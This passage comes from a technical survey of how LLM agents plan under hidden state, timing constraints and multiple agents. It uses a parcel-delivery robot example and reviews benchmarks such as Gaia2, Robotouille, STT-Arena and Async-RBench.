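Whether the parcel task has such a plan depends on what happens when the robot tries a useless action. If nothing happens, this eight-step plan works: move to A, pick up, move to B, put down, move to C, pick up, move to B, put down. One half delivers the parcel and the other half has no effect on it. The robot can also leave out the first "put down", which shortens the plan to seven steps, the minimum for a blind robot. If it found the parcel in A, it then carries it to C and back before putting it down in B.

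If useless actions are forbidden, no plan exists. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) uses the standard rule that an action is applicable in a belief state only if it is applicable in every state in it. The parcel might be in A or C, so the robot may not try to pick it up in either place. The robot can't learn which by moving around without sensing, so it can never pick the parcel up. A test designer can avoid this by writing actions without preconditions. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) mentions this option but adds that preconditions help planners by reducing the number of actions to consider.

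The same choice matters in an example from *Answer Set Planning* (2022). A security robot must make sure that a window is locked. It knows that the window is shut but not whether it is locked, and flipping the lock changes locked to unlocked and back. According to the survey, no fixed sequence of actions works, so the robot has to check the window first. But this is true only if actions that can't take effect in the current state are forbidden. If they did nothing instead, the robot could push the window up, flip the lock, push the window down and flip the lock again, and the window would end up locked whether or not it started that way.

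Cifuentes points out that a blind agent can also reach its goal without knowing it. After four steps of the eight-step plan, the parcel is in B with probability 0.7, but the robot can't tell whether it is there. Tests that ask agents to announce when they have finished therefore measure both whether the agent reached the goal and whether it knew it had.

### Hidden facts that look like chance

Suppose the robot can't see, useless actions are harmless, and it begins every trial by trying to pick up the parcel in A. Over many trials, this fails 30% of the time because the parcel is somewhere else. A gripper that slips 30% of the time would produce the same failure rate, but retrying in A during the same trial can distinguish the two cases, since a second attempt can succeed only if the parcel is there.

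| Attempts allowed | Success if the gripper slips 30% of the time | Success if the parcel is in C 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 70% |

Each slip is a new random event, but the parcel's location stays the same throughout a trial. If the first attempt fails because the parcel is in C, all later attempts will fail too. Researchers who know the hidden state can tell the two explanations apart by repeating a trial from the same initial state, because if the actions are deterministic, the same actions will always have the same result.

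When an agent fails to pick up a parcel from A, it may have to consider both that the gripper slipped and that the parcel is elsewhere. If the gripper slips 20% of the time and the parcel is initially in A with probability 0.7, one failed attempt lowers that probability to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.3) = 0.32, and a second lowers it to 0.09. An agent with a belief state can use this evidence to work out when to look elsewhere, while an agent that follows a rule such as "always retry" ignores it.

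### Hidden states and unknown rules

Unknown rules, such as what the gripper can lift, are a separate problem from hidden state. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) includes both in a grid game. The agent collects keys and leaves through a door, but sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it. The contents of some cells stay hidden until the agent spends energy to measure them. Other cells are visible "rule tiles" whose effects the agent isn't told. Using one gives the agent a key half the time if it has plenty of energy, but can create a hazard if its energy is low.

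Mathematically, unknown rules can be treated as part of the hidden state. In one version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's method, the belief covers both. If the robot is unsure which of two locations holds the parcel and which of two rules describes its gripper, its belief covers four combinations. The distinction between unknown rules and other hidden facts still matters in a test, because rules usually carry over from one task to the next. A robot has to learn only once what its gripper can lift, but it has to find each new parcel.

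Some methods give agents time to learn before the task begins. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the agent explores for a fixed number of steps without a goal, and a summary of what it learned goes into its prompt. This exploration can reveal rules, hidden facts or both, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show which helped. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a program that learns the rules without seeing the true state. Its planner worked best with a reward for exploration, while a comparison method that had access to the state worked best without one.

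### How far do models plan before they look?

An agent in a partly hidden world can plan a little, look, and plan again, or it can guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these strategies conservative and aggressive. Its conservative agents use only facts they have read or observed. Its aggressive agents make up the rest and plan again when the environment rejects an action. For each strategy, the model either writes the actions itself or writes PDDL files for a classical planner to solve. The researchers tested all four combinations with DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

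Their first domain, Coin Collector, has nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which one contains the coin, but not how the rooms connect. The researchers also gave the models the complete map for each of the 100 tasks. With the map, models that wrote their own actions solved 98% to 100% of the tasks on the first attempt, whichever strategy they used.

Some aggressive agents without the map received ten statistics about the layouts, for example that one room is directly west of another in 83% of cases. The table shows results for the agents that wrote their own actions, with failures and model calls averaged per task.

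| Model | Strategy | Solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Conservative | 100% | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | Aggressive | 99% | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Conservative | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Aggressive | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
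| Qwen3.8-27B | Conservative | 100% | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aggressive | 100% | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.62 | 2.62 |

Guessing without statistics reduced model calls by 3% to 19% and caused about three failed attempts per task. Guessing with statistics reduced calls by 41% to 43%. However, the conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of this reduction comes from better information rather than guessing.

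The comparison leaves out agents that use probabilities to decide where to look first. In the parcel task, a conservative agent is not allowed to use the 70% chance that the parcel is at A, so it chooses between A and C arbitrarily and needs five steps on average. It makes two model calls, one before it looks and one after. An aggressive agent immediately plans a delivery from A. It makes only 1.3 calls on average, but its pick-up fails in 30% of trials. The best policy is to go to A first, because the parcel is probably there, and look before trying to pick it up. This takes 4.6 steps on average and never causes a failure. Huang and colleagues leave agents of this kind to future work.

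A rejected action did no harm in these tests because it left the state unchanged. If one inapplicable action ended the attempt at a task, as in the tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, every task with a rejected action would count as failed.

Huang and colleagues also ran ordinary search programs on Coin Collector. A program with the complete map needed 4.09 actions on average, and one that had to explore needed 7.15. Both solved every task, so comparing an exploring agent's number of actions with the shortest path would again make the agent look much worse than it is.

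### Household tasks in ALFWorld

ALFWorld (2021) is a set of household tasks that agents can carry out in a simulated 3D house or through text. Huang and colleagues built a simpler text version with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers and 15 objects. The agent has to move a specific object to a given place in another room. It starts without knowing how the rooms connect or where anything is. When it enters a room, it sees the furniture and the names of the adjacent rooms, but it may have to open a cupboard to see what is inside. The agents received no statistics, but common sense helps because the objects are in realistic places.

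When the models wrote their own actions, the results were similar to those for Coin Collector. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved 98% to 100% of the tasks with either strategy. The aggressive agents made 33% to 38% fewer model calls but had more failed attempts (2.83 against 1.33 for DeepSeek-Flash, and 2.67 against 0.14 for Qwen3.8-27B). The results for Gemini-3-Flash cover only ten of these tasks.

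The methods that used PDDL did much worse, and here the conservative strategy did not reduce failed attempts. With DeepSeek-Flash, the conservative version solved 63% of tasks with 11.58 failed attempts per task, while the aggressive version solved 75% with 10.65. With Qwen3.8-27B, the conservative version solved more tasks than the aggressive one (30% versus 26%) but again had more failed attempts per task.

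Planning from observed facts alone helps only if the agent records them correctly. When DeepSeek-Flash used the conservative PDDL method in Coin Collector without the map, about 96% of failures occurred because the model recorded the wrong location for the agent, typically by copying the starting room instead of updating the location.

### Are probabilities treated as facts?

Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat the statistics they receive almost as facts. Models writing PDDL often included connections they had not observed but which were likely according to the statistics, and they included the most likely ones most often.

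This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary PDDL cannot express "83% likely". A connection is either in the file or not. An aggressive agent has to decide whether to include it, and including one that is 83% likely is sensible. Failures caused by wrong guesses also fell by 42% to 46% with the statistics.

Gemini-3-Flash sometimes wrote down a likely connection after observing that it didn't exist, which is a better sign of overreliance on the statistics. Its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task when it received the statistics. The other two models showed no such increase. The researchers calculated perfectly accurate statistics from the test tasks themselves. Nobody has measured how much misleading statistics would harm these agents.

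### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder keep the probabilities outside the language model. After every action, their program, the Belief-State Engine, performs the two-stage Bayes update and gives the model the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task, but not the past actions and observations. In principle, the model doesn't need that history, because the best next action depends on the past only through the belief state. The model may still choose a worse action. The program must be given all the rules in advance, including how often each observation is wrong.

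One test used the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe yields an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If a second reading agrees, the probability of being right rises to 97% and the average to about +6.7 points, so it is better to listen again before opening a door.

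The table shows the results for GPT-4o over 40 trials, each of which started with a free reading.

| What the model sees | Safe door opened | Extra listens | Average discounted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
| The latest observation only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Its own belief, written in prose | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |

In a repeat run with the same settings, the engine's agent opened the safe door in 21 of 25 trials, or 84%, so the first result of 95% may have been lucky. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's points runs from −4.41 to 8.24, which the paper incorrectly describes as excluding zero.

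The model that wrote its belief in prose may also be a poor comparison. Its recorded belief was always 50:50, but the scoring program enters 50:50 whenever it can't read a probability, so the model may never have given a usable one.

The abstract mentions six comparison methods and a replication on an open model, but the results section reports only two of the methods and no replication. ReAct, one of the missing methods, would have shown the model its full history. Without that comparison, the experiment can't test the central claim that a model does better with a calculated belief than with the history itself.

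The second task is to break into a network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, so there are 2⁶ = 64 states. The engine's agent averaged −2.80 points and the prose version 7.87, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that neither is clearly better. The Tiger result is promising for a small problem with known rules, but the network result doesn't extend it to a larger problem.

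### Does the agent look before it acts?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that 7.3% of agents' actions in fully observable tasks were inspections. This low rate shows at most that the agents didn't check their own work. When part of the state is hidden, an agent that doesn't look may lack a fact it can't get by reasoning.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes scoring three abilities separately: recognising that the evidence is insufficient, choosing an action that would improve it, and using the result. It suggests giving the agent two versions of a task, one that tells it to look and one that only makes looking possible. If a robot finds the parcel when told to check location A, but tries to pick it up without checking when not told to, it can use information but doesn't recognise that it needs any. This is a position paper and contains no results.

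Pezeshkpour and Hruschka recorded when agents paid for information in their grid game. Most of the five models did so mainly in the first few steps and spent later steps mostly moving. This shows that the models seek information without being told to, but not that they seek it at the right moments. The game also has noisy observations, spreading hazards and changing rules, so the success rates of at most 50% can't be attributed to hidden information alone.

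### What does it pay for information?

Liu and colleagues use a standard rule for deciding when to seek information. An agent should choose the information that most increases the expected value of its next decision, after subtracting the resources used to get it, and should act immediately if no information is worth those resources. Suppose the robot could ask a colleague where the parcel is. The answer would reduce the average delivery from 4.6 steps to 4, so asking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than 0.6 steps. If the parcel were equally likely to be in either room, the answer would save one step on average. At 95% and 5%, it would save only 0.1. Testers can vary the probabilities and the time asking takes to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

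Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) did this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one kind of task, a prize is in one of three boxes. The agent can guess or first check a box, but checking multiplies any later reward by a factor between 0 and 1. When given the probabilities, the model followed the researchers' optimal policy in 94% of tasks, compared with only 23% without them. The 23% figure is another comparison with a better-informed agent, because the optimal policy depends on the probabilities. A fairer comparison gives the model the probabilities both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Turning off reasoning lowered the match rate from 94% to 20%.

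The policy, as the paper describes it, is also not always optimal. Under this policy, the agent guesses if the most likely box has a probability above the factor, and otherwise checks that box. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, the policy is to check first, which is worth 0.35, but guessing immediately is worth 0.40. The average reward doesn't depend on this policy, and it also rose with reasoning, from 0.436 to 0.625.

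In a more realistic task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one property of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. Without estimates of how likely each format was, the model always ran a test first, whatever the relative penalties for testing and running the code. Training it to maximise its reward didn't change this. When the researchers supplied estimates based on the file's name, the model adjusted to the penalties and sometimes ran the code first.

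### Does its confidence match the evidence?

Ding and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B to estimate its chance of answering factual questions correctly without looking anything up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between its estimates and its actual success rate was 0.618, so the estimates were almost useless for deciding when to search. A simple statistical correction, fitted on other answers, reduced the gap to 0.029.

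Tests with hidden states can also score a belief directly. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Before the robot looks, stating 70% for A and 30% for C gives an average score of 0.42. Stating 50% for each gives 0.50 and claiming to be certain of A gives 0.60, so an agent that claims certainty does worse on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

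The Brier score also depends on what the agent chose to observe. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's network task, the engine's exact probabilities scored 0.908 and the prose version scored 0.779, where lower is better. No method can beat an exact update on average when both use the same evidence, so the prose version probably gathered more useful evidence or was lucky. To measure confidence separately from the choice of observations, a researcher can calculate the probabilities that each agent's observations justify and compare its stated beliefs with those.

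## What changes when the world moves and actions take time?

In every version of the parcel task so far, the robot could think for an hour without the rooms changing, because the world is static, actions are instantaneous and happen one after another, and thinking is treated as taking no time. The standard lists of assumptions don't mention thinking time because it makes no difference in a static world.

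In a timed version of the robot example, each action takes one minute, and the door between A and B closes permanently at minute 10. The gripper still never slips, and the robot knows where everything is. One robot thinks for eight minutes and finds the shortest plan, which has four steps. Another thinks for two minutes and uses the six-step plan with the unnecessary detour through C.

| | Eight minutes of thought, four steps | Two minutes of thought, six steps |
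|---|---|---|
| Starts to move | Minute 8 | Minute 2 |
| Enters A | Minute 9 | Minute 5 |
| Holds the parcel | Minute 10 | Minute 6 |
| Is back in B | Never | Minute 7 |
| Has delivered the parcel | Never | Minute 8 |

A classical test would give the first plan a length score of 1 and the second 0.67. When planning time counts, the first robot ends up locked in A with the parcel. The robot gets back through the door three minutes after it starts the short plan and five minutes after it starts the long one, so it can think for about seven minutes before starting the short plan and about five before starting the long one. If it has the six-step plan at minute 2, it can look for a better one until minute 5 and still have time to use the six-step plan. If it keeps thinking after that, it may fail to deliver the parcel.

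### Durations and overlapping actions

Plan length also stops measuring quality when actions can overlap. Suppose a kitchen robot has to bake bread, which takes 10 minutes, and wash up, which takes 6. Doing one job after the other takes 16 minutes, while washing up as the bread bakes takes 10, yet both plans have two actions. A longer plan can even be faster. If the robot first spends one minute on a setting that halves the baking time, then washes up while the bread bakes, it needs three actions but only 7 minutes.

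*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the extension of PDDL that planners used in the 2002 competition to handle such tasks. It introduces durative actions, whose conditions and effects each have a time attached. Moving between rooms in the parcel task could look like this:

```
(:durative-action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - room)
  :duration (= ?duration 1)
  :condition (and (at start (robot-at ?from))
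                  (over all (open ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot-at ?from)))
               (at end (robot-at ?to))))
```

The robot must be in the first room when the action starts, and the door must stay open throughout. The robot leaves the first room at the start and is in the second only at the end. In between, it is in neither, so it can't pick anything up.

Overlapping actions can interfere, so a validator needs rules for simultaneous changes. One rule, which Fox and Long call "no moving targets", forbids two actions from using the same fact at the same instant if one of them is changing it. A fact must also be true for some time, however short, before an action that needs it can start, so the robot must leave a tiny gap between arriving in A and starting the pick-up. With these gaps, three one-minute actions take slightly more than three minutes, and with the four-step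 plan the robot must stop thinking slightly before minute 7.

PDDL2.1 lets a task's designer specify what makes a plan good, such as the lowest total time or fuel use. Fox and Long remark that people almost never judge real plans by the number of actions alone. That number also depends on how the designer divides up the work. *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011), a commentary on PDDL2.1, objects that effects can occur only at the start or end of an action and that a condition can't apply to just part of it. Fox and Long answered that a designer can split such an action into several smaller ones. A move that needs a door open only in its last ten seconds would then count as two actions, although the robot does the same thing.

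The model can also be stricter than reality. Fox and Long recommend modeling an action as using all its energy at the start, and recharging as adding energy only at the end. Two overlapping actions then can't use the same energy. But if a rover's battery is too low when it starts digging, a validator will reject a plan to dig while charging, even if the real rover would never run out.

Giving actions durations doesn't make the world change on its own, because the agent still starts every change. The full version of PDDL2.1 has a further level for spontaneous events, which the 2002 competition left out because planners couldn't yet handle it. The 2004 competition added facts that change at set times. The closing door is an example. If the task file gives the closing time, a planner can still write a complete plan in advance, and the only difficulty is being quick enough. If the file leaves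 out the closing time, the robot also has to notice that the door has shut, so the test is no longer fully observable.

### Cooking with delays

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025) tests overlapping work in a simulated kitchen. When the agent puts a patty on the stove, a countdown starts, and the patty is cooked after a set number of steps. A good agent cuts the lettuce in the meantime. The countdown advances one step with each action, including waiting, but not while the model is thinking, so slow models aren't penalized.

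The delays make the task larger because a complete description of the situation must include every countdown. With *n* timers and delays of *d* steps, the number of states can be multiplied by up to (*d* + 1)ⁿ, which is 64 for three timers of three steps each. The countdowns are predictable, so one could still write them as ordinary facts and give the whole task to a classical planner.

With ReAct, GPT-4o solved 47 of 100 tasks without delays and 11 of 100 with them. Delays are only part of the reason for the drop. The delayed tasks also have more kinds of equipment and a new recipe, soup, and their shortest plans average 43 steps, compared with about 30 for the tasks without delays. In the three most similar pairs of tasks, success fell from 77% to 30%, but the delayed versions still need longer plans. On the delayed tasks, 53% of failures came from breaking the rule that a station can hold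 only one item, an error that has little to do with timing.

The effect of delays is clearer in the agent's successes. Without delays, 26 of the 47 successful attempts used the fewest possible steps, compared with only one of the 11 with delays. Agents lost steps, for example, by standing at the stove until the food was ready. They fail if they use more than 1.5 times the necessary steps, so waiting can make a correct plan fail.

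This step limit matters when comparing later results. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B solved 31% of the delayed tasks with ReAct and 72% with a new graph-based method, but runs were allowed three times the necessary steps. On a task that needs 21 steps, the new method averaged 37 steps, and the original rule would have stopped it at step 31.

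### Gaia2: a phone that doesn't wait

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone where simulated time passes while the model generates text. The phone has 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service, and 101 tools for using them. The apps contain the data of ten fictional users, each with 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other content. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, each with a request and a schedule of events, such as a friend's reply. The reply may arrive, or a deadline may pass, while the model is still reasoning.

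The agent makes one tool call at a time. Before each call, the program shows it any new notifications, which by default cover messages, emails and similar events. The agent has to open the relevant app to find out about other changes. It can also wait, in which case the clock jumps to the next event so that the test doesn't take hours.

A program then checks every action that changed something against a reference list written by the annotators. It applies four tests:

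- The agent used the right tools the right number of times, with the right details. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of a message.
- No action came before another that it depends on.
- Timed actions fell within a permitted window.
- No action on the list is missing.

Agents can read as often as they like because reading changes nothing, but it takes time. The checker matched human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. It wrongly rejected about 5% of the correct attempts, which lowers all scores slightly.

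Five of the seven conditions have their own scenarios. The other two, noise and agent-to-agent, modify scenarios from a smaller set of 160. The table shows the average success rate over three runs, in per cent.

| Condition | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order, such as updating contacts' ages | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
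| Search | Combine facts from many places | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Ambiguity | Ask when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | Change course, for example when a friend proposes another time | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Time | Act on schedule, for example order a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
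| Agent-to-agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| Average | | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

Noise probably lowered GPT-5's score by about 13 points, from an average of 48.2% across the five original conditions to 35.4%. Its 69.2% score is for execution tasks alone, so it isn't the right baseline for the noisy scenarios, which include other kinds of tasks. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses four of the five capabilities from the smaller set and counts 128 scenarios, which fits an even split of 32 each.

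GPT-5's score of zero on timed tasks is more striking because the model led in most other conditions. Froger and colleagues ran it at three levels of effort, which control how long it reasons before acting.

| GPT-5's effort | Execution | Search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 |

More reasoning raised scores on execution and search tasks but lowered them on timed tasks. To confirm that slow generation was the cause, the researchers repeated the timed scenarios with generation taking no simulated time. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of these tasks but was too slow to finish them in time.

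The other two thirds of the scenarios failed even when thinking took no time. Some of them need several actions at almost the same moment, which an agent limited to one call at a time can't always manage. Froger and colleagues tried an agent that can make several calls at once. It used less time and fewer tokens but did not perform better.

A timed score also depends on the provider's hardware, since the same model giving the same answers will meet more deadlines on faster chips. The models tested are from 2025, so the zero is weak evidence about models from late 2026, which may be faster, better at choosing how long to think, or both.

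An agent could save time by thinking and acting at once. If the robot thinks for seven and a half minutes before it moves, it gets back to the door at minute 10.5, which is too late. But every sensible plan starts with going to A, so the robot could walk there while it is still thinking and get back at minute 9.5. Most agents can't do this because they read, think and act in turn. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets several copies of a model work in parallel and see one another's text as it appears, so one can watch for new input while another reasons. Existing Qwen models could use it for video, games and system monitoring without special training. They could also design their own arrangements of parallel copies, though not yet reliably.

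### Events that break a plan

Even with unlimited time to think, an agent may fail to change its plan when the world changes. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this in *STT-Arena* with 227 tasks in which an event makes the obvious plan fail. Before accepting a task, they run that plan to confirm that the event disrupts it. The events include expiring bookings, vehicles that move to another depot and breakdowns that spread from one site to others. Each event occurs when certain conditions hold, such as a delivery vehicle being on its way, and doesn't depend on how long the model thinks.

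The best of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, followed by GPT-5.4 with 34.5%. Claude's success rate fell from 41.8% on easy tasks to 23.7% on hard ones, in which one problem leads to others. The models did fairly well when a time window expired or a vehicle was in the wrong place, and badly when priorities changed or a failure spread. Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found three recurring errors. Agents carried on with the old plan, misread the reason for an error message, or changed the plan without checking that the new one met every requirement. For example, an agent might keep retrying a blocked route.

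The researchers also ran four models on versions of the tasks without the events, to separate the events' effect from the tasks' difficulty. All four did better, and their ranking changed. This is better evidence than the Robotouille comparison because the underlying tasks are the same in both versions.

Some of the failures may come from errors in the tasks, however. A language model wrote the tasks, and one worked example contradicts itself. An agent has to deliver insulin to a clinic before 08:00, but the clinic opens at 08:00. An emergency then changes the clinic's closing time to 12:00 in the program, but the simulated customer says it is 10:00. Three people reviewed the final tasks, so such errors may be rare.

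Another 30 tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user. Claude did so in 52.2% of attempts, higher than its score on easy tasks. But an agent that gave up on every task would get all 30 right and score 13.2% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini's 12.9%. Every task contains a disruption, so the design also favours agents that expect one, since they never lose points for changing a plan that was still good.

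### News that should change nothing

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which the agent should leave its work as it is. A main agent gives parts of a job to helper agents and keeps working in the meantime. Their reports arrive one by one, and things may have changed by then. The 200 tasks, 25 for each of eight situations, are adapted from Gaia2 and four other benchmarks. Nine agents each attempted every task three times.

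An agent may respond correctly to a report and then fail at something else, so success rates alone can't show how it handled the report. Zeng and colleagues score the response separately, from 0 to 100, by averaging a process score and an outcome score. The process score covers whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept valid work, avoided forbidden changes and checked the result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals but never checked the revision. No changes were forbidden, so it met two of the three process requirements that applied. Its final proposal was right, so its score was 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2 ≈ 83.

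| Situation | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable information arrives late | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary | 29.1 |
| Outdated report | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting reports | New evidence contradicts a ranking of likely causes | 31.2 |
| Duplicate report | The same completion message arrives twice | 8.6 |
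| Partial result | Separate columns arrive before the merged table | 21.3 |
| Helper fails | One courier declines its part of a delivery | 12.2 |
| Wider effects | An audio file turns out to affect every slide | 57.5 |
| Slow helper | A key diagnosis is late while capacity shrinks | 60.7 |

The lowest average is for duplicate reports, which contain nothing new. This fits the idea that agents react too much, but the evidence is mixed because a run scores 0 if the agent finishes before the report arrives, and the eight situations use different tasks. Overall scores range from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.

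Programs that knew the right response scored 96 to 99, so impossible requirements don't explain these low scores. When the researchers let three agents continue as if the report had never arrived, the agents still scored 4 to 16, because carrying on sometimes preserves valid work. Telling the same three agents to rebuild their whole plan after each report raised their normal scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, but the researchers did not check whether the agents followed the instruction.

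Zeng and colleagues also found that agents succeeded on the whole task 26.0% of the time on average when reports arrived during the work, and 29.7% when the reports all arrived together at the end. If the runs were independent, each agent's difference would have a standard error of two to three points, and only two of the nine differences were more than twice that. But all nine agents did worse when reports arrived during the work. If the agents' results were unrelated, this would happen by luck only about once in 500 times, but the agents share the same tasks, so the true probability is higher.

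One recorded case shows how the timing of reports can matter. Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a helper still had half of the required plans, which ended the run and cancelled the helper. When the reports arrived together, the same model received both halves and passed. However, the helpers redid their work in each run, so differences in report quality may explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

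### Keeping the timing repeatable

Each of the four benchmarks controls when events happen. Otherwise, two agents would rarely face the same situation, and a researcher could not rerun a failure.

| Benchmark | When an event occurs | Does thinking cost time? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotouille | A set number of steps after the agent starts a process | No |
| Gaia2 | At a set time, or a set interval after another event | Yes, unless the researchers switch this off |
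| STT-Arena | When the situation meets a condition | No |
| Async-RBench | When the agent has reached a certain point and the report is ready | Only through a limit of 40 minutes per run |

In Async-RBench, a controller holds each report until the work it affects should exist. It delivers at most one new report at a time, then gives the agent one to four turns to respond before delivering the next. If the right moment has not come after a maximum delay, the controller releases the report anyway and records that it did so.

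Gaia2's events follow the same schedule in runs with the same starting state and random seed. The model's speed can still vary from run to run, so an email may arrive before an action in one run and after it in another. When a provider's server fails or refuses a request, the researchers stop the clock and later restart it with an estimate of the normal generation time. This makes the comparison fairer but removes a delay that real users would experience.

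Tying events to the agent's progress has a different drawback. If the door closes as soon as the robot picks up the parcel, every robot faces the same problem, but being fast doesn't help. If the door closes at minute 10, speed matters, but a fast robot may never have to deal with a closed door. Tying events to progress is therefore better for testing replanning, while tying them to the clock is better for testing whether an agent thinks for the right amount of time.

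Controlled release also creates awkward moments deliberately, so the scores don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Each Async-RBench task has only one scored event, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent handles a second surprise while still dealing with the first.

A fixed schedule can also exaggerate small differences. If the door always closes at minute 10, a robot that gets back to B at minute 9.9 always succeeds and one that gets back at minute 10.1 always fails. If the door is equally likely to close at any time between minutes 6 and 14, they succeed 51% and 49% of the time. The chance of success then rises from 0% to 37.5% for the robot that thought for eight minutes and falls from 100% to 87.5% for the one that took the detour. As with the slipping gripper, random closing times would require many runs per task, though testers can use the same set of random closing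 times for every agent.

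## What changes when other agents act too?

Suppose the gripper never slips, the robot sees every room and the doors stay open, but a second robot also works in the building. Only the single-agent assumption fails. How much this changes the task depends on the other agent's goals and what it controls.

| Other agent | What it wants | Example in the parcel task |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | The same goal | A second robot helps to bring a load of parcels to B. |
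| User | The result, but it holds information and controls that the first agent lacks | A customer knows which parcel is hers and has to unlock the door from inside. |
| Agent serving someone else | Its own goal, which may be compatible | A second robot has orders to keep the floor of B clear. |
| Opponent | Something that rules out the first agent's goal | A second robot keeps taking the parcel to C. |

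The helper agents in Async-RBench and in Gaia2's agent-to-agent condition are teammates.

### Joint actions

A joint action lists what every agent does in the same step, so with two robots the transition function becomes γ(s, a₁, a₂). Each robot has the ten actions of the original task and can also wait, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 joint actions. A third robot would raise this to 1,331. Some joint actions need their own rule. For example, either robot can pick up the parcel in A, but they can't both pick it up at once.

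If one planner decides for both robots, as for the 49 vehicles in one of the competition tasks, the task is still classical, only larger. In 2008, Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak gave such tasks a standard form called multi-agent STRIPS, in which every action belongs to one agent. A fact is private to an agent if no other agent's actions require or change it, and public otherwise. An action that requires or changes a public fact is also public.

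Suppose robot 1 works only in A and B, robot 2 works only in B and C, and a parcel has to get from A to C. Each robot has six actions: two moves, two pick-ups and two put-downs. The only fact that both robots' actions depend on or change is whether the parcel is on the floor of B, so only picking up and putting down in B are public. The robots only have to agree that robot 1 puts the parcel down in B before robot 2 picks it up, and each can plan the rest alone.

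Brafman and Domshlak proved an upper limit on the time needed to plan for several cooperating agents. The limit grows exponentially with how densely the agents are linked and with the number of public commitments each has to make, but only polynomially with the number of agents. Planning for a hundred robots that pass a parcel along a corridor can therefore be easier than planning for three robots that depend on one another at every step.

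### When each agent sees only a part

In multi-agent STRIPS, one planner can still settle everything in advance. A Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process) describes agents that choose separately as they go along. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, use one to define a test of customer service. Its main parts are:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent;
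- a transition function, which takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state and the agents' observations;
- a reward that depends on the shared outcome.

In their version, only one side acts per turn. Sending a message is an action, and receiving one is an observation.

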